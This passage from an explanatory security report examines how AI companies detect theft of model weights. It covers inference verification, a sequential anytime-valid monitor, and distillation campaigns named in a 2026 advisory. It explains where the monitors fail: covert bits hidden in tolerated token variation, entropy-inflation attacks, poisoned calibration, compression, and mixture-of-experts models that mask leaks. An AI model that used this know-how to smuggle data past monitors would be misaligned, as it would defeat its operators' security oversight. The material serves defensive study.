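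The assumption of independence is worse, because an alarm that can't detect a certain kind of theft on the first day usually can't detect it on the hundredth either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Larkfield's monitoring can detect the thief's method, and that if it can, it has a 4% chance of doing so each day. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 2%, but the thief's chance of escaping detection for 160 days rises from 4% to 50%. For the 10-day theft, the chance of escape barely changes, from 82% to 83%. The simple formula can therefore make defenders much too confident of catching slow thefts.

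The daily chance of detection can also change during a theft. It falls as a machine's baseline absorbs the extra traffic, and it rises if the defender keeps a running total, since each day adds evidence. Larkfield's record of distinct files works this way for downloads. For a serving machine's answers, the defender needs to total something other than bytes.

### Recomputing the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking whether the answers are the ones the model should have given. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting number, the seed. A second machine with the same model, question and seed should nearly always pick the same token. Tampered answers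 will differ from the second machine's picks somewhere.

The check, known as inference verification, works like this:

1. A gateway records each question and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server draws a random sample of these records.
3. It runs each question and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
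4. It scores the mismatches and passes the suspicious ones to the security team.

Checking an answer is faster than writing it because the server can process all the answer's tokens at once instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to ten times.

Machines that haven't been tampered with can also produce different outputs from the same prompt and seed, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the load on the machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, only one next token ever appeared, and at nearly all the others there were two. With a smaller model on machines they controlled themselves, only one token appeared at 99.8% of the points. A verifier has to tolerate this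 variation, so a thief can exploit it.

This leads to a limit on the leak:

bits leaked per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept)

No information can leak at a position where the verifier accepts only one token, and at most one bit can leak where it accepts two. This limit applies even to attacks not yet known, as long as the system's assumptions hold. Rinberg and colleagues expected real leaks to be much smaller.

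They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, they estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

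The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. At 1%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average, but at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any. If Larkfield checked 10 million tokens a day, it would get 100,000 false flags at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower one. Analysts couldn't investigate every flagged token at either rate, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine flags into alerts.

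Compression reduces the benefit of slowing a theft. If the verifier stretches a theft to 200 days and the thief compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the theft takes 12.5 days. With a 2% daily chance of detection, and under the simple formula's assumptions, the thief's chance of escaping rises from under 2% to 78%. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who also controls the prompts can double the rate of the leak, which reduces the slowdown from 200 times to about 100.

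The verifier doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The figure of 460 comes from the same formula as before, with answers in place of days. Independence is a much safer assumption here because the defender samples at random. The verifier may still fail to recognise a tampered answer in the sample.

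The guarantee holds only if the logs are complete and unalterable, the attacker cannot influence the seeds or predict which answers the verification server will check, and no other channel, such as the timing of the replies, carries information. The verification server must also perform the checks and report the results correctly. It holds another copy of the weights, which Larkfield would have to protect, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so Larkfield could limit its outbound traffic far more strictly than a serving machine's.

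The method detects tampering but prevents it only if the company holds back each answer until the check is complete. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model with a smaller one, which may need a modified check and could allow a larger leak. The same check also finds software faults, which makes it more attractive to companies. Rinberg and colleagues thank an adviser for lessons from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, but don't say where.

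### Evidence that adds up

A monitor that checks every answer has many chances to raise a false alarm. Even if each honest answer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, the monitor will probably raise a false one within the first 700 answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a way to avoid this problem.

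Their monitor keeps a score, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too wide to be a near-tie between two tokens, and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and *λ* is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. An answer with the mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without it halves the score. On an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise.

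The alarm fires when the score reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever reaches that score is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and the researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that *q* is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. In practice, the monitor keeps seven scores, each with a different minimum width for the mismatch, and averages them.

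This looks far better than six false alerts a day, but the guarantee holds only while the model, equipment, software and mix of prompts stay the same as during a trusted calibration period. If Larkfield changed something every month and recalibrated, the 1% would apply to each month separately. If an intruder was already active during calibration, the monitor would treat the theft as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against two simulated attackers. The weaker attacker doesn't know which token the verifier expects, and the stronger one can work it out. For each test, the researchers built 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same set of 250.

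| Model | Tokens that differ on an honest server | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: sequences caught at the highest leak rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the researchers tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the most serious of Rinberg and colleagues' token classes. This rule missed the weaker attacker every time and raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use of their classes, so the result shows the need to combine the evidence more than it shows that their scores are useless.

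The stronger attacker was much harder to catch. At the lowest leak rate, the monitor caught at most 5.6% of sequences on any model, and it missed nearly everything on the last two models in the table. Honest servers running those two models produce three to four times as many mismatches as the others, which makes theft easier to hide. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, as do many of the largest current models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

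More calibration data might help. The researchers estimated *q* from only 125 answers per model, so the monitor has to allow for a rate of up to 5.6% even for a mismatch that never occurred during calibration. With 10,000 answers, that allowance would fall to about 0.07%, and a smaller excess would count as evidence.

The results also show that a constant probability of detection per answer describes this kind of monitor poorly. Against the stronger attacker at the highest leak rate on Qwen3-32B, the median alarm came after 30 answers, and 80% of alarms came between the 26th and the 39th. A constant probability with the same median would have spread 80% of alarms between about the 5th answer and the 100th. The monitor needs time to gather evidence and then detects the theft quickly, but if it gathers no evidence, it may never detect the theft.

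Even the leaks that got through were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking Larkfield's 800 GB model would take 213 trillion tokens of answers, 27 times the 8 trillion the company expects to generate in the model's lifetime. If the model were compressed 16-fold, leaking it would still take 13 trillion. The weights would have to shrink about 27-fold to fit into the lifetime output, and at that ratio the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test score fell from 56.5% to 48.4%.

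Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that stealing a small secret takes far fewer tokens than stealing model weights. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Larkfield should therefore keep the keys to its encrypted backups off its serving machines.

The simulated attacks also relied on the customer receiving detailed token probabilities with each answer. Anthropic's interface does not provide them, and Google is withdrawing them for recent Gemini models. Withholding them would block the attacks as tested, though the researchers expect that slower attacks could work without them.

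### Copying that moves no weight files

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into a server. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but many AI companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train a competing model.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also say Moonshot used a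 significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the April charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Some details of the advisory need caution, since it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The practice also occurs outside China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

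Every size-based signal misses distillation. At 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens take up 4 GB, 1/200 the size of Larkfield's model. If a rival collected 10 billion tokens over 600 days through 1,000 accounts, each account would receive about 67 kB a day, less than many web pages. The registry would record no download, and the outbound traffic would be ordinary answers to customers. Inference verification would find nothing wrong either, because each answer is exactly what the model should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation needs an entirely different set of defences.

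Distillation gives the rival less than stealing the weights would. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, but the agencies say the technique has greatly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs.

The agencies recommend watching for warning signs in the behaviour of customer accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and coordinated activity across groups of accounts. These signs also have a base-rate problem, since a legitimate business that runs its software day and night may look much the same.

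NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that providers could do this without telling the account holder, so an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and might not be told. The campaigns spread their requests over several providers and resellers, so each company may see only a small part of the activity. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records.
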